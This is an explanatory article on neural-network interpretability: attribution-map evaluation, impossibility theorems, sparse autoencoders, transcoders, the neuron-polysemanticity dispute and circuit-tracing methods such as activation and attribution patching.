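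But ROAR may partly favour smooth maps. With Grad-CAM, it deletes whole regions, whereas with a pixel-by-pixel map it often deletes scattered dots whose neighbours carry nearly the same information. When the CIFAR-10 study blurred its own method's maps, they did about as well as Grad-CAM's. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes a persistent bias towards blurry maps, both in ROAR and in a related test called ROAD. Another problem is that the new network can use the positions of the deleted pixels as a cue to the answer, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes.

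A more basic problem with using ROAR to investigate a particular model is that it measures the accuracy of retrained networks, not of the original. Suppose the original classifier relied entirely on graffiti to recognise freight cars, and the map showed this correctly. With the graffiti removed, a new network could learn to recognise the cars by their wheels and be just as accurate, so ROAR would give the correct map a low score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant cue has been removed.

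### The impossibility theorems

People who consult an attribution map often want to know what would happen if the input were different. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that SHAP and Integrated Gradients cannot show this in general.

The proof covers every method that has the sum property and is also linear. Linearity means that if a model simply adds up separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would give it alone. There are two assumptions:

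- The baseline lies at least partly outside the range of values that the user is asking about. A black image usually does.
- The class of models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with a piecewise linear function outside it. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough.

Three functions of a single feature show how the proof works. The baseline is 0 and the actual value is 1:

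$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = \min(3x,\; 2 - x), \qquad h(x) = \max(x,\; 1 - x)$$

All three equal 1 at $x = 1$. With only one feature, the sum property fixes the score as the output at 1 minus the output at 0, which is 1 for $f$, 1 for $g$ and 0 for $h$. So $f$ and $g$ have the same score, although a small increase in $x$ raises $f$ and lowers $g$. And $f$ and $h$ have different scores, although they are identical for every $x$ above 0.5. A feature can therefore have a positive score even if increasing it would lower the output, and a score of zero even if changing it would change the output.

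Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any two behaviours a user might want to tell apart. They treat the user as running a statistical test on the scores, and prove that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity here is the guaranteed rate of detecting an effect that exists, and specificity is the guaranteed rate of correctly reporting that there is none. If a rule is guaranteed to detect 90% of real effects, it can be guaranteed to correctly identify at most 10% of the features that have no effect. Random guessing that ignores the map does equally well.

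This is a worst case over all the models in the class, and trained networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores predicted the effect on the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the example, did better on some tables. On images, no method did much better than guessing. But the image experiments treated single pixels as features, so they don't show that a bright region of a map is equally uninformative.

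Much more is possible once the question is narrow. If the model is linear, all these methods give the right answer. If the question concerns a small enough change to one feature, the plain gradient is reliable, while SHAP and Integrated Gradients still aren't, because they also depend on what the model does near a distant baseline. For larger changes, the user can skip the map and run the model repeatedly. Suppose the output can change at most $L$ times as fast as the feature. The chance of detecting an effect of size $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$, using $n$ random trials, is then

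$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five trials give a 92% chance. The number of trials needed rises steeply with the number of features, and ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray would take about 20,000. Testing one definite change takes much less computation. To find out whether a classifier would still recognise a particular freight car without its graffiti, someone can paint over the graffiti in an image editor and run the model once.

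*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that a single group of correlated features can make ordinary attribution scores fail, even for very simple functions. It also proves that scoring features in groups can avoid this problem, which is a reason to score regions instead of pixels.

### Changing the map without changing the answer

The functions $f$ and $h$ also show how someone could manipulate a map. They give identical outputs near the example and differ only near the baseline. According to the theorem, a network can have any chosen score for a feature while its behaviour around the example stays the same. A developer could in principle hide a classifier's dependence on a watermark by changing its output for nearly black images, which users are unlikely to submit.

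That proof shows that such networks exist, but it was not demonstrated on a deployed product. For practical attacks, Adebayo and colleagues cite Ghorbani et al. and Kindermans et al., who show that people can manipulate saliency maps in unintended ways. Kim and colleagues report that their sharing-ratio method resists targeted manipulation, and they credit this to its use of the model's forward computation instead of gradients.

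Maps can also be unstable when nobody is attacking them. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) measured how much maps change after slight changes to the image, with lower scores meaning more stable maps. Grad-CAM scored 0.27 on the convolutional network ResNet-50 and 1.94 on the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Attention rollout was the most stable method on ViT-B/16, at 0.09, but it was hardly better than chance at finding the object, so a stable map can still be wrong.

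### Recent results on vision transformers

The same benchmark tests 13 attribution methods on eight image models, using 1,000 photographs from a version of ImageNet that includes outlines of the objects. One measure, the Pointing Game, is how often the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box around the object. Because these boxes cover 59% of the image on average, even random points often fall inside them. A stricter measure is the share of the map's total score that falls inside the object's exact outline.

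| Method | Box: ResNet-50 | Box: ViT-B/16 | Box: EfficientViT-B2 | Outline: ResNet-50 | Outline: ViT-B/16 | Outline: EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| VarGrad | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Random | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Grad-CAM works well on ViT-B/16 but falls below the random baseline for boxes on EfficientViT-B2, a transformer with a form of attention that needs less computation. Across all eight models, the average correlation between the rankings of methods was only 0.35, so a method's good results on one architecture are weak evidence that it will work well on another. None of the methods tested with outlines put more than 60% of its score inside them.

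These figures may not measure accuracy, because the model may not have used the object to make its decision. Neuhaus and colleagues found that a classifier labeled photographs "hummingbird" because of the feeder. A correct map of that decision would highlight the feeder and fail the test.

In *HiLRP*, which has the same lead author, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) applied existing LRP rules to five newer transformers and found a different weakness. The total relevance either vanished or grew to several times the logit, so the maps no longer divided up the prediction, yet they still located objects well. The paper proposes new rules that keep the total under control and reports a Pointing Game score of 0.97 on EfficientViT. This is the strongest recent result for transformers of this kind, but it comes from the method's own developers.

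The *HiLRP* paper also examined Faithfulness Correlation, a popular test that masks random sets of pixels and compares the change in output with the pixels' attribution scores. The results were indistinguishable from noise for every model and method combination, because modern vision transformers often make the same prediction when part of the image is missing. Removing patches cumulatively, as in the BiCAM experiments, distinguishes the methods more clearly.

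### Recent results on language models

Deleting the words that a map marks as important may change a language model's output very little, because the model can often fill the gap from memory. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) removed the sentences that various methods had marked as the source of a model's output. The effect was limited for every method because the model could still write something plausible. A small effect may therefore mean either that the map was wrong or that the model had already learned the fact.

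Some tests weaken words in proportion to their scores instead of deleting them. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) found that this can be unfair, since methods with different average scores leave different amounts of the text intact. The paper adjusts the scores so that every method keeps the same expected amount of text. Even after this correction, some methods found a small set of words that was enough for the answer, while others found evidence spread across the text.

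*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) reports more encouraging results for CAGE, which combines ordinary attribution scores into a graph. (The graph's nodes are pieces of text, so it isn't an attribution graph in the sense used here.) On two question-answering datasets with Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, CAGE beat the standard approach in all 40 deletion tests, by 11% on average. These results show that the scores can improve, but not how close they are to being correct.

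*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that neither main family of attribution methods is faithful. Gradients don't predict how removing a word will change the model's output, while deletion methods give the model inputs unlike those it was trained on. The paper proposes including masked text in training so that deletion becomes a fair test, but this doesn't help with a model that somebody else has already trained.

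*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) provides the most direct recent comparison of attribution scores with interventions. It scored 116 concepts inside a language model and then steered the model by artificially changing concepts' activations. The size of the SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores had a correlation of 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effects. A score's sign did not reliably predict the direction of the effect. These scores were for internal concepts, not words, but the failure to predict direction is what we would expect from the impossibility theorems.

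No attribution method has done well on every architecture and every measure in independent tests. For now, a map is best used to choose which part of the input to intervene on, and the intervention is still needed to test whether the model depended on that part.

### Two different complaints

The tests above all check whether a map locates the evidence correctly. Better propagation rules and more realistic replacements for deleted pixels can reduce this kind of error. But even a perfect map leaves out what the model recognised and how it used that information, as the freight car's paint and container wall showed.

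Evidence that maps get the location wrong therefore doesn't show that circuits are better. Circuits can even inherit the same errors. Kim and colleagues calculate how much one concept influences another with Integrated Gradients, which they chose based on insertion and deletion scores. If that method can misjudge a pixel's effect on the output, it can also misjudge a graffiti concept's effect on a "freight car" concept.

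## How are concepts identified inside a network?

Researchers have to find both a graffiti concept and a "freight car" concept in the network before they can measure how the first affects the second. The simplest approach is to treat every neuron as a concept. When that fails, researchers look for directions that combine many neurons, either by supplying examples of a concept they already have in mind or by training a second network to find the directions.

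### Single neurons

Some neurons are easy to match to a concept. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) identifies a neuron that distinguishes Commonwealth English from American English in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model.

Many other neurons are polysemantic, like the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cats and cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. If this neuron were a node in a circuit, a reader would not know which of the four it stood for.

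Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, and superposition is the most widely discussed explanation for it. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against treating the two as the same thing. In superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction across several neurons. This is useful because, as *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* points out, 1,000 neurons with one concept each could represent at most 1,000 concepts, and recognising dogs alone takes many.

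Suppose two neurons, whose activations can be negative, represent four concepts with these directions:

| Concept | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Graffiti | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Wheels | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Snow | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| Palm trees | −0.8 | 0.6 |

Graffiti with a strength of 5 produces the activations (3, 4), and wheels with a strength of 5 produce (4, −3). The first neuron is strongly active in both cases, so it looks polysemantic, but a later layer can still separate the concepts. For the activations (3, 4), the graffiti direction gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, while the wheel direction gives 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0. If both concepts are present, the activations are (7, 1), and each direction gives 5, the correct strength.

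Graffiti and snow together produce (0, 0), so the network loses both. Superposition therefore works only if interfering concepts rarely occur together.

A neuron can also look polysemantic because the observer lacks the right concept. A hypothetical example from the discussion under the post on superposition is a neuron that tracks entropy. The neuron becomes more active when a system gets warmer and when two separate gases mix, so an observer who lacks the concept of entropy wrongly concludes that the neuron has two meanings.

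### Concept activation vectors

If a concept is a direction, one way to find it is to show the network examples. Been Kim, Martin Wattenberg and colleagues introduced this method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2018). To find the direction for graffiti, a user collects photographs with graffiti and random photographs, records a layer's activations for both, and fits a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector $v_C$ is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points toward the graffiti side.

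The next step measures how the logit for class $k$ changes as the activations move a little in that direction:

$$S_{C,k}(x) = \nabla h_k\big(a(x)\big)\cdot v_C$$

Here $a(x)$ is the layer's activations for image $x$, and $h_k$ is the rest of the network, which turns them into the logit. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which $S_{C,k}(x)$ is positive. A score of 0.9 for graffiti would mean that moving the activations slightly towards graffiti raises the "freight car" logit for 90% of freight car photographs. The user repeats the procedure with other random photographs to check that the score doesn't depend on one particular sample.

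Unlike an attribution map, TCAV can separate the effect of graffiti from that of the container it is painted on, but only if the example photographs separate the two. In the earlier example, the weights from the graffiti, container and wheel neurons to the logit were 1.5, 1 and 1. A pure graffiti vector, (1, 0, 0), gives a sensitivity of 1.5. If most of the graffiti photographs also showed containers, the vector might be (0.8, 0.6, 0), which gives 1.5 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 1.8. The user would then attribute part of the containers' effect to graffiti.

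The score also ignores how large each effect is and doesn't show where in the image the concept appears. TCAV tests only concepts the user has thought of, which is a more serious limitation for someone looking for unknown faults. A user would have had to suspect the hummingbird feeder already to find it this way.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without being given any concepts. It is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations $x$ as a longer list of concept activations $z$, most of which are zero, and then reconstructs the original from that list. Hosokawa, Kawakami and colleagues (2025), in *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models*, give the standard equations:

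$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ detects one concept, and the matching column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction that the concept contributes to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts both matrices and the constants $b$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{x} - x\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

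The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the concept activations, and the number $\lambda$ sets how heavily they count.

The two-neuron example shows why this loss favours the graffiti direction over the neurons themselves. For the activations (3, 4), an SAE with the four directions from the table needs only the graffiti concept, at 5. It reconstructs the activations perfectly, with a penalty of 5λ. An SAE whose concepts were the two neurons could also reconstruct them perfectly, but it would need activations of 3 and 4, with a penalty of 7λ. (The training must also fix the length of the decoder's columns, because otherwise it could halve every activation, double the columns and reduce the penalty for nothing.)

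Some SAEs limit the number of active concepts directly. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* uses a version called TopK:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs only the reconstruction error. The study trained these SAEs on the residual stream at each layer of three vision transformers and chose ones that left less than 15% of the variance unexplained. The error nodes in a circuit represent the unexplained part, $x - \hat{x}$.

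Bricken and colleagues used an SAE to split the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model into more than 4,000 concepts, many of which people could interpret. But the loss rewards only accuracy and sparsity, so a concept may not mean anything to a person. SAEs trained on transformers with random weights can also score well on common measures of interpretability, so a good score doesn't prove that the network learned the concept. The user also has to choose the number of concepts, and two SAEs trained on the same layer can find different ones.

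### Transcoders

An SAE describes the activations at one point in the network, but not how the network computed them. A transcoder imitates a computation instead. It has the same kind of encoder and decoder as an SAE, but it reads the input of an MLP block and tries to predict the block's output:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{x} - \mathrm{MLP}(x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

Each transcoder concept has an encoder vector that determines what activates it and a decoder vector that it writes to the residual stream. Researchers can build a replacement model by substituting transcoders for the MLP blocks, which lets them follow the computation through concepts instead of polysemantic neurons. In a cross-layer transcoder, a concept can also write to later layers.

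Transcoders imitate MLP blocks imperfectly. Hosokawa and colleagues trained transcoders on a version of Cell2Sentence, a language model that identifies a cell's type from a list of its genes. Replacing all the MLP blocks with transcoders raised the model's loss from 2.48 to 4.63. Removing the blocks altogether raised it to 12.67, so the transcoders recovered about 79% of what the blocks contributed. A transcoder could also predict a block's output well but compute it differently from the original neurons.

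### How does a concept get its name?

An SAE or transcoder returns concepts as numbered directions without names. To name a concept, researchers run the model on many inputs, collect the ones that activate it most strongly, and look for what they have in common. In the residual replacement study of vision transformers, researchers found it helpful to also show the most active patch and the class of each image. This way, they identified a concept in an early layer that responds to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner lies neatly within a patch, and one in a later layer that responds to the foreheads of various animals.

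Each layer can have tens of thousands of concepts, too many for people to name by hand, so language models write many of the labels. Neuronpedia, for example, lists a concept from layer 32 of Qwen3-32B that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite labelled "clamping". A reader can't tell from the label alone whether the concept responds to a tool that holds wood in place or to code that keeps a number within limits, and would have to look at the examples.

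A clear label can be too narrow. According to *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a concept that researchers labelled "God" might also respond to vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text with no apparent connection. The examples that activate a concept most strongly can look consistent while the weaker ones, which are usually more numerous, don't fit the label.

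Hosokawa and colleagues examined 20 randomly chosen concepts from one layer of the transcoder for Cell2Sentence and found only seven that consistently matched a specific gene or gene family. Many of the others responded to fragments of spelling. One responded to the letters "AM" in LAMC1 and LAMTOR4, two genes with different functions. Someone who had seen it respond only to LAMC1 might have labelled it "laminin genes" and put a false biological claim into a circuit.

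A label based on activating inputs also doesn't show how the concept affects the output, which can only be tested by intervening. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o 'pensamento' da IA* (2026) describes a 2024 case in which Anthropic amplified a Golden Gate Bridge concept in Claude 3 Sonnet. The model then mentioned the bridge even in answers where it was irrelevant. This is much better evidence for the label than a set of similar examples, but the concept may also respond to other things.

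### A separate map for each concept

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) presents Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), a method that shows both what the model recognised and where. CRP starts with the same backward pass as LRP, but at a chosen layer it keeps the relevance of one concept and sets the rest to zero before continuing to the pixels.

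In the freight car example, the graffiti neuron's relevance split into 7.5 for a painted patch and −1.5 for a plain one. Suppose the container neuron's relevance of 3 splits into 2 for the painted patch and 1 for the plain patch, while the relevance for wheels goes elsewhere in the picture:

| Map | Painted patch | Plain patch |
|---|---|---|
| Graffiti only | 7.5 | −1.5 |
| Containers only | 2 | 1 |
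| Ordinary LRP | 9.5 | −0.5 |

The ordinary map shows that the painted patch mattered. The separate maps show that most of the patch's score came from the paint and a smaller part from the container wall underneath. Adding up the maps for all the concepts in a layer gives the ordinary map but loses this breakdown, which CRP keeps.

CRP can also select the example images used to label a concept by how much the concept contributed to the output, rather than by how strongly the images activate it. For instance, murals might activate a concept most strongly, even though it contributes most to the model's decisions on photographs of freight cars.

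The method inherits any errors in LRP's rules. Its original form also treats each channel of a convolutional network as a concept, so the map for a polysemantic channel mixes several meanings.

### Are concepts easier to interpret than neurons?

The residual replacement study tested whether SAE concepts are an improvement on raw neurons. For each layer, the researchers randomly selected 640 visualisations of concepts and neurons. They rated each one as interpretable (1), maybe interpretable (0.5) or not interpretable (0), without knowing whether it showed a concept or a neuron. Because the researchers were used to looking at such pictures, they also recruited 16 non-experts.

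Both groups of raters found the concepts significantly more interpretable than the neurons at every layer. Ratings were generally higher in the early and late layers than in the middle, where concepts included vanishing points and the narrow space between two objects. The researchers separately annotated 6,600 concepts, 200 for each layer they examined in the three models. They grouped similar ones into categories and checked each other's interpretations.

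This is good evidence that SAEs make the units of these vision transformers easier to interpret. But a rating of "yes" means only that a person saw a pattern in the selected images.

### The dispute over neurons

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, published an essay called "Neural Networks Are Already Clean". He argued that most neurons have one main meaning and that researchers, including himself, had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous.

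He now thinks that this neuron detects V shapes, such as the pointed face of a cat or the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Hindustan Times, it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. This contradicts an older explainer, *what are polysemantic neurons*, which said that neurons of this kind had responded only to cats and cars in tests. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

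Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" as an alternative to superposition, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and gains related ones. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* quotes the essay at length, including the example of a neuron that detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another neuron responded to "pr", to some Bengali text and to apparently random strings from web addresses. When Cammarata translated the Bengali and decoded the strings, he found "pr" words in both.

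The essay's figures are much higher than earlier estimates:

| Model | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | All 307,200 neurons | 1.7% interpretable |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Random sample of 500 neurons | About 70% with one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles | About 90% with one main job, 7% with two related jobs, 2–4% not yet understood |

A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity. A neuron whose activity is positive for one thing and negative for another can therefore count as two clean poles.

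As Mowshowitz points out, these figures don't show a like-for-like improvement. In the 2023 project, GPT-4 wrote short explanations of the neurons, and the 1.7% are the neurons whose explanations accounted for more than half of the variance in their activations. A neuron can have one main meaning and still fail that test if its weaker activations follow a different pattern. The 70% comes from a random sample of 500, which gives a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the main uncertainty is what counts as one meaning.

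In IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, calls the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. According to Hindustan Times, he also worries that understanding some of what a neuron does will not guarantee a complete picture, because neurons can have other effects in combination.

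His objection about definitions is hard to answer from the published examples. An observer with enough freedom to choose an abstract description can find something in common between almost any two inputs. The V-shape explanation is stronger because it makes predictions about new images, and images like the dobermann and the snail shell could have refuted it. Comparable tests on a random sample of language-model neurons would do more to settle the dispute than further examples. Cammarata himself calls the Qwen3-32B audit preliminary, and a technical paper on the language-model experiments is still to come.

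The human ratings of vision transformers don't refute Cammarata either. He studied MLP neurons in language models, whereas the SAEs in the vision study decompose the residual stream, so the raw neurons they were compared with appear to be individual entries of that stream.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE concepts, and they built a method for tracing circuits directly through neurons. Sparsity alone doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning. But neurons are practical as nodes because they are parts of the original model and need no second network to imitate it. Naming them is difficult. Even if Cammarata's 90% figure is right and holds for the neurons in a circuit, about ten nodes in a graph of 100 poles would have no single main meaning.

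## How is a circuit traced from one concept to the next?

Once researchers have chosen the nodes of a circuit, they need to measure the edges. The most direct way is to change one node and see how the rest of the model changes, but this takes too many runs when there are thousands of nodes. Researchers therefore estimate the edges from gradients, or rebuild the model so they can calculate the edges from its weights.

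### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an internal activation with its value from another input and measures the change in output. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives the example of a language model continuing "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb such as "are". Changing "keys" to "key" gives a second prompt, which requires "is". A researcher runs the model on both prompts, then runs it on the first prompt again with one activation copied from the second. If this makes "is" more likely, that activation carried information about whether the subject was singular or plural.

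The effect of a node with activation $a$ on a metric $m$, such as the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are", is

$$\mathrm{IE} = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

Here "do" means the researcher sets the activation by hand and lets the model compute everything after it as usual. If the metric is −2 on the clean prompt and 1 after the replacement, the effect is 3.

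Because the two prompts differ in one word, patching finds only what depends on that word. An activation that encodes "this text is in English" has the same value in both prompts, so its measured effect is zero even if the model's output depends on it. Setting the activation to zero would reveal this dependence, but Hanna and colleagues cite a warning that a zero can be outside an activation's normal range and break the model even when the node is unimportant.

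The residual stream also lets researchers patch a single edge. Each component's input is the sum of all earlier components' outputs, so a researcher can replace one component's contribution to one later component and leave it unchanged for all the others. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes path patching, which extends this to a longer route through the model.

The drawback is the number of runs, which grows with the number of examples times the number of components, according to *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025). GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges when the nodes are attention heads and MLPs, so testing every edge on 100 pairs of prompts would take more than three million runs. Tracing circuits between concepts takes even more, because concepts are far more numerous than attention heads.

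### Attribution patching

Attribution patching uses the gradient to estimate what activation patching would find:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = \nabla_a m\,\big|_{a = a_{\text{clean}}} \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

One run on each prompt provides the activations, and one backward pass provides the gradients for every node. For an edge, the calculation uses the gradient with respect to the input of the later node. Hanna and colleagues point out that this is essentially gradient times input, with the second prompt as the baseline. It differs only in scoring parts of the network instead of parts of the input.

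Attribution patching therefore also fails when a function saturates. Suppose a "freight car" score depends on the activation $a$ of a graffiti concept as $m = \min(1, a)$. The activation is 2 in a photograph of a wagon with graffiti and 0 in a photograph of the same wagon without it. Patching in the 0 lowers the score from 1 to 0. But the gradient at $a = 2$ is zero, so attribution patching estimates no effect and would leave the graffiti concept out of the circuit.

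The estimate can also be too large. If $a$ goes from 0.5 to 2.5, the score rises by only 0.5, because it stops at 1. But the gradient at 0.5 is 1, so the estimate is 1 × 2 = 2.

| Clean $a$ | Patched $a$ | Actual effect | Attribution patching | Average of five gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.8 |

Overestimates of this kind also occur in real models. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared the two methods on a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the actual effects and were about twice as large as those effects. For the worst outliers, the effect levelled off as the activation moved gradually from one value to the other, as in the second row of the table.

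Despite these errors, attribution patching was good at finding circuits. Syed and colleagues compared it with ACDC, an automated method that patches edges one at a time and discards those with little effect. In two of three tasks, attribution patching was better at recovering the circuits that earlier researchers had worked out by hand. An estimate can be wrong by a factor of two and still separate important edges from unimportant ones. Syed and colleagues recommend using attribution patching to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest.

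Attribution patching fails completely with KL divergence, a popular metric that measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original ones. Before any patching, this distance is zero, its minimum, so the gradient is zero for every node and edge.

### Better estimates

Hanna and colleagues addressed saturation with EAP-IG, short for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. It runs the model on several blends of the two prompts and averages the gradients:

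$$\mathrm{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial z_v}$$

In this formula, $z$ and $z'$ are the word vectors of the clean and the corrupted prompt, $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of the earlier node $u$ for each prompt, and $z_v$ is the input of the later node $v$. $L$ is the loss, and $m$ is now the number of blends. They found five blends sufficient. The last column of the table above shows what five gradients would give in the graffiti example if the concept's activation changed evenly from one blend to the next.

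They tested the method on six tasks with GPT-2 Small, and judged a circuit by how much of the model's behaviour remained when everything outside it received activations from the corrupted prompt. EAP-IG's circuits did at least as well as those from plain attribution patching, though circuits based on actual activation patching were sometimes better than EAP-IG's. EAP-IG also works with the KL divergence, because the gradient is not zero on the blended prompts.

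Relevance Patching keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from LRP. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) use LRP rules that treat attention weights and normalisation factors as constants in the backward pass. They tested the method on 100 pairs of prompts in which the model must identify who receives something, as in a sentence where Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a bottle of milk to Mary. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.956, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. The gains were smaller for attention outputs.

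Like attribution patching, Relevance Patching needs only one backward pass, but it doesn't solve every case of saturation. In the graffiti example, the estimate can still be zero, because under the usual LRP rules no relevance passes back through a neuron that is off.

All these methods depend on the choice of the second prompt. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that different choices for the same task lead to systematically different circuits. The paper's method, spectral circuit analysis, needs no contrasting prompt. It takes many examples of a task, averages the gradients over several paraphrases of each, and looks for gradient directions that the examples share. On 12 tasks in two small language models, it performed comparably to or better than attribution patching and its variants. But it ranks whole attention heads and MLP weight matrices, so it doesn't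 show how one concept affects another.

### Sparse feature circuits

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) was among the first papers to apply these estimates to SAE concepts on a large scale. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. An SAE's reconstruction and its error add up exactly to the original vector, so they could treat the concepts and the errors as parts of the model without changing its output. They estimated the effect of every concept at every word, using integrated gradients with ten steps, and kept the concepts whose effect was above a threshold. They then did the same for the edges.

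One circuit explains how the model chooses between "do" and "does" after "The athlete that the managers like". The verb has to agree with "athlete", although "managers" is closer. The circuit has two routes. In one, concepts detect that the main subject is singular and promote singular verbs in general. In the other, concepts detect the start of the clause about the managers and help move information about the subject to the end of that clause.

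This circuit had 86 nodes, few enough to label by hand, but it preserved only 21% of the model's performance. Across four types of sentence, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the performance on average, whereas explaining half took about 1,500 neurons. Marks and colleagues also counted individual entries of the residual stream as neurons, so their result is consistent with the finding by Arora and colleagues that MLP neurons are as sparse as SAE concepts.

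The edges in these circuits are still gradient estimates. A concept in one layer often affects a concept in the next through an MLP, whose neurons switch on and off, so the size of the effect depends on what else is active. Transcoders avoid this problem because they replace the MLP.

### Cross-layer transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), in which a concept reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps to reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

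$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

The vector $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ holds the concept activations, and $\hat y^\ell$ is the CLT's reconstruction of the MLP output $y^\ell$. JumpReLU sets a value to zero if it is below a threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Training minimises

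$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell}\lVert \hat y^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\big(c\,\lVert W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{\ell}\rVert\,a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

where $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants that the researchers choose, and $W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{\ell}$ contains all the vectors that concept $i$ writes.

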